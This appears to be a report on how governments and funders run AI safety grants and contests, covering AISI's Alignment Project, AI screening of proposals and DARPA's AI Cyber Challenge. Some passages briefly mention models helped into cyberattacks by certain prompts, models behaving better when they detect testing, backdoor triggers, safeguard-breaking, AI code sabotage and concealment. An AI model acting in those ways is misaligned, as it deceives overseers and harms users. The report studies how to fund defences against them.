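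NIST takes a middle course by encouraging foreign organisations to apply to its consortium but screening every applicant. Each CRADA must name everyone who contributes, even informally or temporarily, and new people can't begin until NIST has returned a signed amendment. This gives NIST a clear record of who took part, but a university student who joins for a three-month project could spend much of that time waiting for the amendment.

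*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, recommends vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. The idea is still sensible, because a researcher who sends questions to a model through a monitored interface poses much less risk than one who can copy the model. Checks should depend on the type of access, and applicants should know the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the government has not published any criteria for choosing "trusted partners" under the executive order.

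### A dispute over a serious flaw

Suppose a publicly funded university team has early access to a company's new model. On 1 March the team tells the company that a certain kind of prompt makes the model help with cyberattacks. The company thinks a proper fix will take six months, so it asks the team to publish nothing until 1 September. It still wants to release the model on 1 May, as planned.

The result depends heavily on what the agreement allows:

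| Clause | When the team can publish | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publication requires the company's consent | Whenever the company agrees | The company can refuse again in September. Customers may never learn about the flaw. |
| The company can comment for 30 days but cannot block the paper | 31 March | Customers know about the flaw before the release, but attackers have the method ready on the first day. |
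| The company can delay the paper for up to 90 days | 30 May | Customers use the model for a month without a warning. Attackers then get the method three months before the fix. |
| The delay ends when the company fixes the flaw or releases the model, whichever comes first | 1 May | The company can gain more time only by postponing the release. If it goes ahead, attackers get the method that day. |
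| The team can announce the flaw at once but must withhold the method until the fix, for up to six months | Warning on 1 March, method by 1 September | Customers can take precautions. The company faces pressure to postpone the release, and attackers have to find the method for themselves. |
| A non-binding memorandum with no clause on publication | Whenever the team chooses | The company can't sue under the memorandum, but it can end the team's access. A separate confidentiality agreement might still prevent publication. |

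The clause that separates the warning from the method works best here, although even a short warning lets attackers know there is something to find. Security researchers face the same problem with ordinary software, and many give the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An AI model can take longer to repair because the company may have to retrain it and check that the training has not caused other problems.

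If the team had instead found that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, publishing the details would give attackers little help, and a six-month delay would mostly protect the company's launch. The agreement should therefore require the company to explain what harm a delay would prevent, and should limit the delay to the details that could cause that harm.

The team should be free to tell AISI or another safety body about a flaw immediately, whatever the limits on publication. Government testers could then check the flaw, look for it in other companies' models and warn the organisations most at risk. A broad confidentiality clause could forbid this, so the agreement needs an explicit exception.

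The funder should also plan for delays to publication. AISI's academic projects usually last four to six months, so a six-month delay could outlast the project. By September the researcher who found the flaw may have moved to another job, perhaps at the company, and the university would need someone else to finish the paper and answer the company's objections. The right to publish would be much more useful if the grant included a small reserve to pay for a few weeks of work after the delay ends.

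## Running a grant call

The Alignment Project's first round is the easiest government call for alignment research to follow from start to finish, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the rules, the timetable and the number of applications that passed each stage. AISI says researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications.

| Stage | Date | Proposals |
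|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July 2025 | |
| Deadline for expressions of interest | 10 September | More than 800 |
| Shortlist | 17 September (planned) | 101 |
| Deadline for full applications | 15 October | Up to 101 |
| Decisions | 5–19 November (planned) | 60 |
| Public announcement | February 2026 | 60 |

About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of the shortlist won a grant. The overall success rate was about 7.5%.

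### The questions and the entry rules

AISI asked for research on how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, or on how to design systems that don't try. Its *Our priority research areas* divides these problems into questions for particular disciplines, arranged roughly from theory to experiment, so that a mathematician or an economist can quickly find a familiar kind of problem. Some disciplines get far more detail than others. AISI says this mostly reflects what its own team and collaborators had worked on so far, and asked applicants not to read it as a ranking. It also accepted ideas outside the list, which keeps some of the advantage that Howell and colleagues found in open topics.

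The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, non-profit or company for the whole grant period. Doctoral students could therefore usually join only as collaborators. People working alone could apply, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to pair them with an organisation that would handle the money. A company that had received more than £315,000 in certain public subsidies over three financial years could be ineligible. AISI checked every applicant's legal registration and finances.

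The guidance welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment. But when asked about career changers with little research experience, AISI said approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. In practice, the call suited an established physicist new to alignment much better than a software engineer new to research.

### From 1,200 words to a shortlist

In the expression of interest, applicants had 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five pieces of relevant earlier work.

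The AI Security Institute judged these on five criteria:

- whether the proposal is relevant to the fund's aims
- whether the plan is feasible in the time and budget
- whether it is innovative, going beyond small improvements to existing work
- whether it is actionable, with tangible outputs and a route to use
- whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver

A proposal had to pass all five criteria. If a typical proposal had an 80% chance of passing each one, and the criteria were independent, only about a third of proposals would pass them all. This rule is hardest on unusual ideas that reviewers find exciting but doubt will work, which are also the ideas private funders are least likely to pay for. A funder could soften the rule by letting each reviewer rescue one proposal per round that failed a single criterion. The demand for actionable work is less of an obstacle for theorists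 than it sounds, because AISI accepted research papers as deliverables and had no preference between theory and experiment.

AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It could read early applications as they arrived, but most researchers apply late. At 20 minutes each, reading 800 expressions of interest once takes about 270 hours, a full week's work for seven people. Having two people read each one would take 14 people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so this was possible, but 20 minutes leaves little time to look up an unfamiliar method or read anything the applicant has published.

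About 700 applicants missed the shortlist and received no individual feedback. They could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, but AISI would reject exact copies. They did not know whether they had failed on relevance, which might mean giving up, or on feasibility, which a better plan could fix. A one-line note naming the failed criterion would have helped, and reviewers had to judge each criterion anyway.

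### Four weeks with an AISI researcher

AISI assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who advised on the scope, method, risks and budget during the four weeks before the full application was due. Sponsors also gave the application a final check. They had reviewed the expressions of interest, so they knew the proposals' weaknesses.

Government funders rarely offer this kind of help, and it probably matters most to people from other fields, who may have a good technique but little idea of which alignment problem it could solve. It takes a fair amount of staff time. If sponsors spent two days on each of the 101 proposals, the work would have taken about 200 days, close to one researcher's working year. Sponsors may also steer unusual projects towards AISI's own view of the field, since few applicants will argue with an adviser whose employer awards the money.

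Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, and they could not tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations, and a separate selection board made the decisions.

### How long it took

AISI allowed itself eight to ten weeks (56 to 70 days) to decide. According to UWE Bristol, UKRI, the national funder, aims by 2031 to decide within 90 days when researchers choose the topic and within 60 days when the funder does. If AISI kept to its dates, in 2025 it roughly matched UKRI's targets for 2031, even with four weeks of coaching included.

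The public list of winners came out about three months after decisions were due, but this doesn't show that AISI decided late. It may have told applicants in November and waited for them to sign their agreements, and the February announcement also introduced new backers. Funders could settle such questions by publishing the date they told applicants the outcome, which is the date that matters to someone deciding whether to take another job.

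A fast call can also be hard on applicants. The Alignment Project was open for six weeks, mostly in August, when many academics are away. Some recent UKRI calls gave applicants much less time. In Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s three-day research grant call ‘unfair on applicants’*, Grainger, a former UKRI employee, argues that very short deadlines keep out the best ideas and teams. Grainger thinks the likely cause was a late budget, which left the research councils little time to spend money they might otherwise have to return to the Treasury.

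### What the applications cost

A grant call also takes up applicants' time. Nobody has published figures on this for the Alignment Project. If each of 800 expressions of interest took three days of work, each of 101 full applications took 15 more, and a day of a researcher's time costs £400, applicants spent about 3,900 days, worth about £1.6 million.

| Stage | Applications | Days each | Total days | Cost |
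|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 800 | 3 | 2,400 | £960,000 |
| Full application | 101 | 15 | 1,515 | £606,000 |
| Total | | | 3,915 | £1,566,000 |

The work of applying costs about £1.6 million, or 6% of the £27 million fund. If an expression of interest took one day instead of three, the cost would fall to about £930,000. Under the original assumptions, unsuccessful applicants did 72% of the work. Some of that work was still useful, because writing a proposal can improve an idea, and a team can send the proposal to another funder.

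The two stages saved a lot of effort. If all 800 teams had spent 15 days on a full application, they would have spent £4.8 million worth of time, three times as much as the two-stage process took.

Applying for a small grant costs far more, relative to its expected value, than applying for an average one. An applicant spent £1,200 of time on the first stage and had a one in eight chance of spending another £6,000 on the second, so entering cost just under £2,000 on average. With a 7.5% chance of success, an application for the average award of £450,000 had an expected value of £33,750. An application for the minimum of £50,000 had an expected value of only £3,750, and the applicant's time would cost more than half of that. Funders should therefore require less work from applicants for small grants.

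Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a private call from autumn 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The foundation expected the first application to take under an hour for someone with a project in mind, and promised a reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. If the Alignment Project's first stage had taken an hour, 800 applicants would have spent time worth about £40,000 on it instead of £960,000. But an easy form attracts more applications for reviewers to read.

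### Signing the agreement and waiting for the money

Winners of AISI's own grants had to accept its standard funding agreement without negotiation. AISI's *How to apply* gave them one week to sign, while the application guidance gave them two. Either is short for a university whose lawyers have never seen the agreement. Researchers keep the rights to whatever they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it. AISI decides on any limits to publication case by case, depending on who pays for the project, so applicants could not know them when they applied.

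The agreement is with the university rather than the researcher, and it ends if the researcher moves to another university. This is a drawback for early-career researchers, who often have short contracts and may have to move.

Projects were supposed to start within two weeks of signing. Several applicants pointed out that nobody can hire a researcher that fast. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables, and that it would not reject a good proposal for that reason alone.

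AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, so the team spends the money first and claims it back after reporting on its progress. Suppose a non-profit wins £300,000 for a year's work and spends £25,000 a month. If it takes two weeks to prepare each report and the government pays 30 days later, the first payment arrives on day 74, by which time the non-profit has spent about £62,000 of its own money. It stays out of pocket by a similar amount for most of the year.

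Waiting for grant money will hardly affect a large university, but a new non-profit with four staff may have to borrow, and AISI does not list interest as an eligible cost. An organisation with too little cash to wait may also look unstable in the financial checks. This matters particularly for AI safety research because many of its specialists work at small, young organisations outside universities.

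Paying in arrears protects the taxpayer because, if a project collapses, the government has paid only for work already done. But this protection is worth less than it may seem. Suppose the average grant of £450,000 lasts a year and AISI paid the first two months in advance. If one of the 60 teams disappeared with its £75,000, the fund would lose about 0.3% of its money. AISI already allows one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, and it could offer this routinely to small non-profits that pass its other checks.

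Reports tied to milestones suit a team building a test, which can promise a prototype in month four, better than a mathematician, who cannot promise a proof. For theoretical work, the milestones should describe what the researcher will attempt and write up. Otherwise, AISI will end up rewarding people who promise only what they already know how to do.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI learned some of this from the Challenge Fund, which it opened in March 2025, almost five months before the Alignment Project. The fund covers a wider range of problems, including cyberattacks and safeguards against AI misuse. Grants run from £50,000 to £200,000, and the upper limit is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world can apply, but companies cannot. Excluding companies avoids most problems with subsidy rules and makes public money less likely to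 fund product development. It also shuts out start-ups, which build many of the tools for testing AI systems.

The original terms were much harder on small organisations. According to the fund's entry on the government's grants website, AISI would normally pay only at the end of the project, after approving a final report. A non-profit with a £200,000 project would have had to cover the full amount itself until then. About three months after the launch, when it had received more than a hundred applications, AISI switched to monthly payments in response to feedback from potential applicants. It also published clearer guidance on costs, a subject that had caused a lot of confusion.

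AISI also shortened its timetable. At first it allowed up to 12 weeks to judge an expression of interest and another 12 to judge the full application, with time in between to improve the proposal. This was hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which DSIT (2025) said the government would name successful projects within 12 weeks. AISI's *Grants* later gave two to four weeks for the first stage, about two for improving the proposal and four for the decision, for a total of ten at most.

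### More applications for less money

Research funders are struggling with the number of applications. Applications to twelve funders around the world rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reported that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. Together, these changes cut the average applicant's chance of winning a grant by almost three quarters.

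AI is a likely cause of rising application numbers because it makes proposals much faster to write, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than the year before, and may be able to fund only about one in 20, but it had also opened the competition to more people. Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice-rector for research and a former member of a council panel, still sees AI as a major factor. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, she describes reading many more proposals that seemed largely machine-written and lacked original ideas.

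Despite this, UKRI wants to halve its processing times by 2031. In autumn 2026 it set out eight measures, which it is introducing from October. The right-hand column shows how each might affect a small field like AI safety.

| UKRI's measure | Possible effect on AI safety research |
|---|---|
| Work with universities to limit applications to popular calls | Universities may put forward established groups and hold back newcomers to the field. |
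| Make larger and longer awards for government priorities | Winning teams can offer secure jobs, but small teams get fewer chances. |
| Let programme directors choose how to assess each call | A safety call could copy AISI's coaching or its short first stage. |
| Interview applicants for riskier awards | Reviewers can find out whether applicants understand a proposal that AI may have drafted. |
| Use distributed peer review more often, so that applicants score each other's proposals | This supplies reviewers where experts are scarce, but rivals read each other's unpublished ideas. |
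| Test a first sift by UKRI staff, who could reject weak proposals | Decisions come faster, but staff may not recognise a good idea in an unfamiliar field. |
| Try weighted scores for several criteria | A brilliant proposal could survive one poor mark, which the Alignment Project's rules prevent. |
| Explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with past applications | The first trial affects no current applicant. |

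Limiting applications is probably the riskiest of these for a young field. Selection involves much luck, and a researcher who can apply only once cannot recover from an unlucky choice of reviewers. When one of the research councils restricted resubmissions, a critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* said such limits "create single points of failure". UKRI answered that repeated resubmissions put extra pressure on assessors.

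### Proposals that no human read

Some parts of the funding system have moved faster than UKRI's cautious plan. In September 2026, an academic network running a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research used AI to reject half of the proposals before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

The details match a call by CRANE (2026), a British network of cybersecurity researchers that had about £580,000 to award in grants of up to £50,000. Its research topics included how to keep meaningful human control when people work with AI. CRANE warned applicants that it might use AI "in initial assessment of proposals", but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a human panel would make the final ranking. If this was the call, most applicants would have expected a person to look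 at their work, although the organisers could argue that they kept their promise because the panel did rank the proposals that reached it.

The saving was probably small. Suppose the machine rejected 50 of 100 proposals, and each would have taken two reviewers two hours each to read. That saves 200 hours, worth about £10,000 at £400 a day. If each rejected team had spent five days on its proposal, £100,000 of work at the same rate was wasted. CRANE did ask for an expression of interest first, but it covered only names, a title, keywords and a budget range, which was too little to judge applicants on. It would have been fairer to ask for a page on the idea and reject weak proposals at that stage.

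La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses algorithms to screen grant proposals but leaves the final decision to people. In its 2025 round, the algorithms, which were trained on successful past applications, flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as unlikely to succeed, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two human reviewers checked the flagged proposals and put 46 of them (38%) back into the competition. The algorithms may have been right about some of the 46, which still had to go through specialist review, but the reviewers disagreed with them far too often for a funder to let such a tool reject applicants on its own.

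Newer models may well do better. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of academic papers with reviews of the same papers by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reported that three former journal editors preferred the AI's review 87% of the time in a sample of the pairs. This is good evidence that AI can find the faults in a finished paper, but predicting which unfinished idea will work is a different task. King and Worthington also warn that AI tends towards conventional views and could make research more uniform. That would be a serious problem in alignment, where nobody knows which approach will succeed and a funder wants its projects to differ.

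UKRI's first trial will compare AI's conclusions about old applications with the decisions people made. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a separate project at the university, which has £106,078 from UKRI and access to both funded and rejected applications. The project is testing four uses of AI, including sifting out poor proposals and acting as a third reviewer. These are sensible first steps, but agreement with past panels is a limited test, because if those panels rejected too many unusual ideas, an AI that always agreed with them would too.

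A funder could learn more from a live trial. It could let AI recommend rejections, then add a random 20 of those proposals, unmarked, to the pile that goes to the panel. If the panel wanted to fund three of the 20, the funder would know that the AI sift was rejecting good proposals, and it could still fund those three.

Using AI to assess proposals raises an extra difficulty in AI safety research, because a proposal might describe an unpublished way to break a developer's safeguards, or a plan to show that the developer's newest model is deceptive. If the funder assesses the proposal with that developer's model, it may be disclosing the idea to the developer and relying on the developer's own model to assess its critics' work. King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". A funder should at least run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, or avoid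 using a model on proposals that concern the model's developer.

Somebody also has to be accountable for the result. When Estonia's research agency planned an AI trial of its own, Moora objected that experts put their reputations behind their judgements and can declare conflicts of interest, while it is hard to know what an AI's assessment is based on or how to challenge it. Moora also fears that researchers will start writing for the algorithm, according to ERR's *Prorektor*. In a related American case, two government staff used ChatGPT to choose humanities grants to cancel. The judge rejected the argument that ChatGPT, rather than officials, had made the decisions, and blocked the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

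People can reject proposals just as opaquely. Eos' *Graduate Students' NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being "Returned Without Review"* reported that the US National Science Foundation had returned dozens of students' applications unreviewed as ineligible, although their subjects seemed to be on its list of eligible fields. The foundation told those who appealed that the decision was final. Whether people or software screen the proposals, rejected applicants need a specific reason and a person who can correct a mistake.

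### The second round

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not keep its promise of a second round in summer 2026. By August, it had stated on the fund's website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, without giving a reason there. AISI does not appear to have opened a new grant call since then, and the October announcement of extra money for the institute did not include one.

Other funders have opened calls, but none is a close substitute for the Alignment Project. In September 2026, ARIA began accepting proposals from teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that it is safe. The Astralis Foundation's call was about the role of middle powers, and CRANE's was about cybersecurity. An economist studying incentives for AI systems, or a physicist trying to make training more predictable, would struggle to fit into any of these calls, but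 the Alignment Project's first round funded both kinds of work.

The change probably hurt the first winners as well as new applicants. AISI's projects were four to six months long, so one that began in December 2025 would have finished between April and June 2026, just as the next round was due to open. A team planning to apply again would have found out late that there was nothing to apply for.

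Suppose a university employs an alignment researcher at a cost of £90,000 a year and has a six-month gap between grants. Keeping the researcher through the gap costs £45,000, which few departments can spare. If the university lets the researcher go, it may need four months to hire a successor once the new money arrives, and the successor may need three more to learn the work, which would bring the gap in research to 13 months. The original researcher may have joined an AI developer in the meantime, which might be good for safety but leaves fewer people to check the developers from outside.

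The usual alternative sources of funding were also unreliable. In early 2026, three British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, had suspended several of their main funding routes. UKRI's head, Ian Chapman, admitted to MPs that poor communication about the changes had made researchers "worry about their jobs", according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI chief blames leaks as cuts ‘not well communicated’*.

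ARIA's new call provides better continuity. Teams can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter. Proposals that miss one cut-off go into the next batch, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so a team whose funding is about to run out knows roughly when it could get a decision on a new proposal. A funder that cannot promise a regular call could still keep a reserve list. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, most of them presumably improved by weeks of work with AISI's researchers. Some will have had serious flaws, but AISI could ask the other teams whether it may show their proposals to other funders, which would cost far less than finding and coaching new teams.

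## Running a competition

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is a well-documented government prize in a field close to AI safety. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, because hospitals, power plants and water systems depend on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain.

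In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest, based on the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers competed in the contest or helped run it, so they know it well but are not neutral.

### The task and the prize money

The organisers took real programs, such as the data transfer tool curl, and planted flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, because an AI model might remember a published flaw from its training data. Each system received a program's full code or a recent change to it, and had 12 or six hours respectively to submit up to four kinds of result:

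- a proof, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave
- a patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working
- a verdict on whether a warning from an automatic code checker is correct
- a bundle that links the results about the same flaw

For example, a system might find that an image viewer relies on the size stated in a file. It could prove the flaw exists with a file that states a false size, and patch the viewer to check the real size first.

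Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*, and the individual awards add up to that figure.

| Award | Date | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business prizes | March 2024 | Seven companies, $1 million each | $7 million |
| Semifinal | August 2024 | Seven finalists, $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final | August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
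| All awards | | | $29.5 million |

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. They paid out $830,000 of it, which brings the total to about $30.3 million.

DARPA committed 71% of the original prize money before the final. It had first planned to support small companies through a funded research programme, but it replaced this with the $1 million prizes and merged the first two rounds so that teams had from March to July 2024 to build their systems (DARPA, 2023). It awarded those prizes at the start of that period (DARPA, 2024), so they worked much like grants. The four finalists who won nothing in the final still had $2 million each from the semifinal. Judging by the entry calculation for prizes, few university groups could have afforded two years of work for a chance at the final prizes alone.

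Universities did well under this arrangement. DARPA's (2025) list of finalists includes three university teams, three companies and Team Atlanta, which combined researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities. Team Atlanta won. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, came second, and Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third.

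The AI developers played a modest role. According to DARPA (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final. Even at list price, their combined donations equalled about 4% of the prize money.

### How the points worked

The scoring reflected how much time each result would save a program's maintainers. A patch was worth up to six points and a proof up to two, because someone still has to write the repair after a proof. A correct verdict on a warning was worth up to one point.

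Points for these results fell steadily from full value at the start to half at the deadline. A team that submitted with a fraction f of the time remaining received 0.5 + f/2 of the full points. In a 12-hour challenge, a proof submitted with nine hours left would earn 1.75 points, and a patch submitted with six hours left would earn 4.5.

A bundle that correctly linked a proof and a patch earned half of their combined points, so this one would add about 3.1 and bring the total to 9.4. If the bundle linked results about different flaws, the team would lose 3.1 points instead, leaving its total two thirds lower than with a correct link. The penalty was large because a maintainer who believed a wrong link would waste a lot of time.

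The organisers then multiplied each team's score on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. This barely lowers the score of a team that is usually accurate, but the penalty rises quickly as accuracy falls.

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.938 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.870 | 13% |
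| 25% | 0.684 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.344 | 66% |

A team with 30 points from ten accurate submissions would lose about 0.002 points for its first wrong submission, so almost any guess is worth making. After ten wrong submissions, an eleventh would lower its score by nearly 0.4 points, but a patch with a one in six chance of earning three points would still be worth submitting.

DARPA wanted teams to experiment, and a heavy penalty for every mistake would have favoured systems that attempted only easy flaws. But under its formula, a system that is wrong half the time loses only 6% of its points, even though a maintainer would have to read and reject half its submissions. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that curl stopped paying for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. A funder who wants a tool that maintainers will welcome could deduct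 a fixed number of points for each wrong submission, at least in the last round.

The penalty for inaccurate patches decided second place, which paid $1.5 million more than third. Only 32% of Theori's patches were accurate, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad ones on a few challenges. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which it would otherwise have beaten.

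Teams designed their systems around the rules. Repeating a valid proof did not reduce accuracy, so every team submitted proofs as soon as it could. Patches were riskier. Three teams wrote some patches for flaws they suspected but had not proved, and all three held these back. One waited until 30 minutes before the deadline to submit them, giving up nearly half the points for more time to find evidence. This was sensible, and DARPA had in effect encouraged it by awarding points for late patches.

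The organisers also used the competition to check patches, testing each one against their own proofs for that flaw and every team's. With seven teams competing, this produced more tests than most organisers could devise alone. A patch that blocked one way of triggering the flaw would fail if a competitor had found another.

### Why the trial rounds mattered

The semifinal exposed two mistakes in the contest's design. A team could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which was unfair to systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final. Supplying each program to the teams had also taken a lot of separate engineering, so the final used OSS-Fuzz, Google's collection of more than 1,000 open-source projects in a standard format for automated testing.

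DARPA then held three unscored rounds before the scored one. The unscored rounds used different challenges under similar conditions, and each team could study its system's records afterwards. The organisers could also test their own equipment. These rehearsals mattered because the scored round ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, so a programming error that an engineer could normally fix in ten minutes might cost a team millions of dollars.

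Reliability explained most of the difference between the scores, even after three trial rounds. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working throughout. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then almost stopped scoring, probably because Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the computer that coordinated its system.

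The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored 70.1 points for proofs, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but finished sixth overall. An error in how it submitted patches left it with 14.2 patch points, against Team Atlanta's 171.

It is fair to reward reliability in a tool that has to run unattended. But if a funder mainly wants to learn which methods work, a single fault such as a full disk should not prevent it from finding out. It could let each team restart its system once for a fixed loss of points, or rerun the failed challenges after the contest without changing the prizes. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that organisers enter a simple system for comparison and record more of what each system does. The AI Cyber Challenge collected data mainly for monitoring and scoring, which made some failures hard to explain later.

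### What the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) first reported that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws. The competition's administrator then reviewed the count and reduced the total to 63, which raised the success rate from 77% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues also use the total of 63. The reason may be that five of the 53 challenges did not count towards the score.

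The teams patched 43 flaws, which was 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, although DARPA's announcement at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. In the semifinal, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems and the AI models had both improved by the final, but the challenges and rules had also changed, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress.

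The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams patched 11. Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which 12 were patched, but their list includes cases where a program merely runs out of memory, which a stricter count might leave out. Even a small number of unplanted flaws is evidence that the systems had not simply learned to recognise the organisers' style.

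Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones crash it, could find roughly half of the planted flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that ordinary fuzzing missed, including some that needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file containing a particular kind of form. Random changes would almost never produce such an input, but AI models could work out the format from the program's code.

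DARPA estimated the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look too cheap, because a bounty pays for a flaw and a task may not produce one. Team Atlanta spent about $103,300 on computing and AI models in the final. It scored 171 points for patches worth at most six each, so it must have produced at least 29 successful patches, at a cost of no more than about $3,600 each. That is still cheap for a repaired flaw, but the figure excludes the cost of building the system.

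Automatic checks also miss bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents and had experts read the results. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, the experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One rejected patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others hid the crash without fixing its cause. The finalists' systems mostly did better, but a funder should have people read at least the patches that decide a large prize.

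### After the contest

Finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, according to DARPA (2024), and all seven did. More than six months after the final, however, Chin and colleagues found the systems largely unusable by anyone but their creators. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computing service, which closed afterwards. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud computers and could not examine a new program without its original setup. Four other teams had released simpler versions or instructions for running their systems locally.

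Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, adapted Team Atlanta's system to run locally. The adapted version found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. The work would have been easier if DARPA had made local use part of the competition. For example, the agency could have withheld $200,000 of each finalist's award until someone outside the team had installed the system on an ordinary server and run it on a new program.

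The extra $1.4 million only partly solved the problem. Each finalist could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But many companies that run critical infrastructure were slow to adopt the tools. Some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations. Trail of Bits had more success with a government project on medical devices, though it had to build a new system for it.

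The contest had prepared the teams poorly for some of this work. The competing systems sent data to a scoring program, but maintainers want reports they can read. The contest's planted flaws and standard formats were also tidier than those in real software.

General AI models soon became strong at the same task. In April 2026, eight months after the final, AISI first evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. The internet company Cloudflare used the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories, and it combined minor flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a test of writing such attacks, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

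Two finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that they were not worried. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now", and Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argued that the finalists' tools are much cheaper than using a developer's best model directly. Both work for companies with a stake in those tools. The tools also depend on the developers. In the final, Trail of Bits spent $20,600 of its $21,100 model bill on Anthropic's models.

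Still, independent findings support the idea that a model needs good software around it. Cloudflare found that asking Mythos to look for flaws covered only a fraction of a large program. It got better results by running about 50 copies with narrow assignments and having a different model try to disprove each finding, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. The security company Semgrep found that adding such software often made more difference than changing the model. The finalists had spent two years building such software, and it can work with newer models.

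A funder planning a two-year contest should expect general models to improve greatly before the final. Prizes for raw ability may therefore pay for improvements that model developers would have made anyway. Prizes for methods of checking an AI system's work are a safer choice, because people will need those methods whichever model does the work.

### Which safety problems can use this kind of scoring

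DARPA could score its contest automatically because it knew where the planted flaws were and anyone could rerun a proof to see the program crash. Only some problems in AI safety are similar enough to suit a contest.

| Problem | What organisers can set up | What would count as proof | What the score could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding backdoors in AI models | Models with hidden triggers | A trigger that reliably switches on the harmful behaviour | Harmful behaviour that arises naturally may look different |
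| Breaking a model's safeguards | Requests the model should refuse | A prompt that gets a useful answer | A confident but useless answer may fool the graders |
| Catching AI systems that sabotage code | Programs with deliberate faults | The fault's location and a test that exposes it | Sabotage subtler than the organisers thought of |
| Finding out what a model is concealing | Models trained to hide a particular fact | The hidden fact | A model trained to hide one fact may be easier to read than one with its own reasons to deceive |
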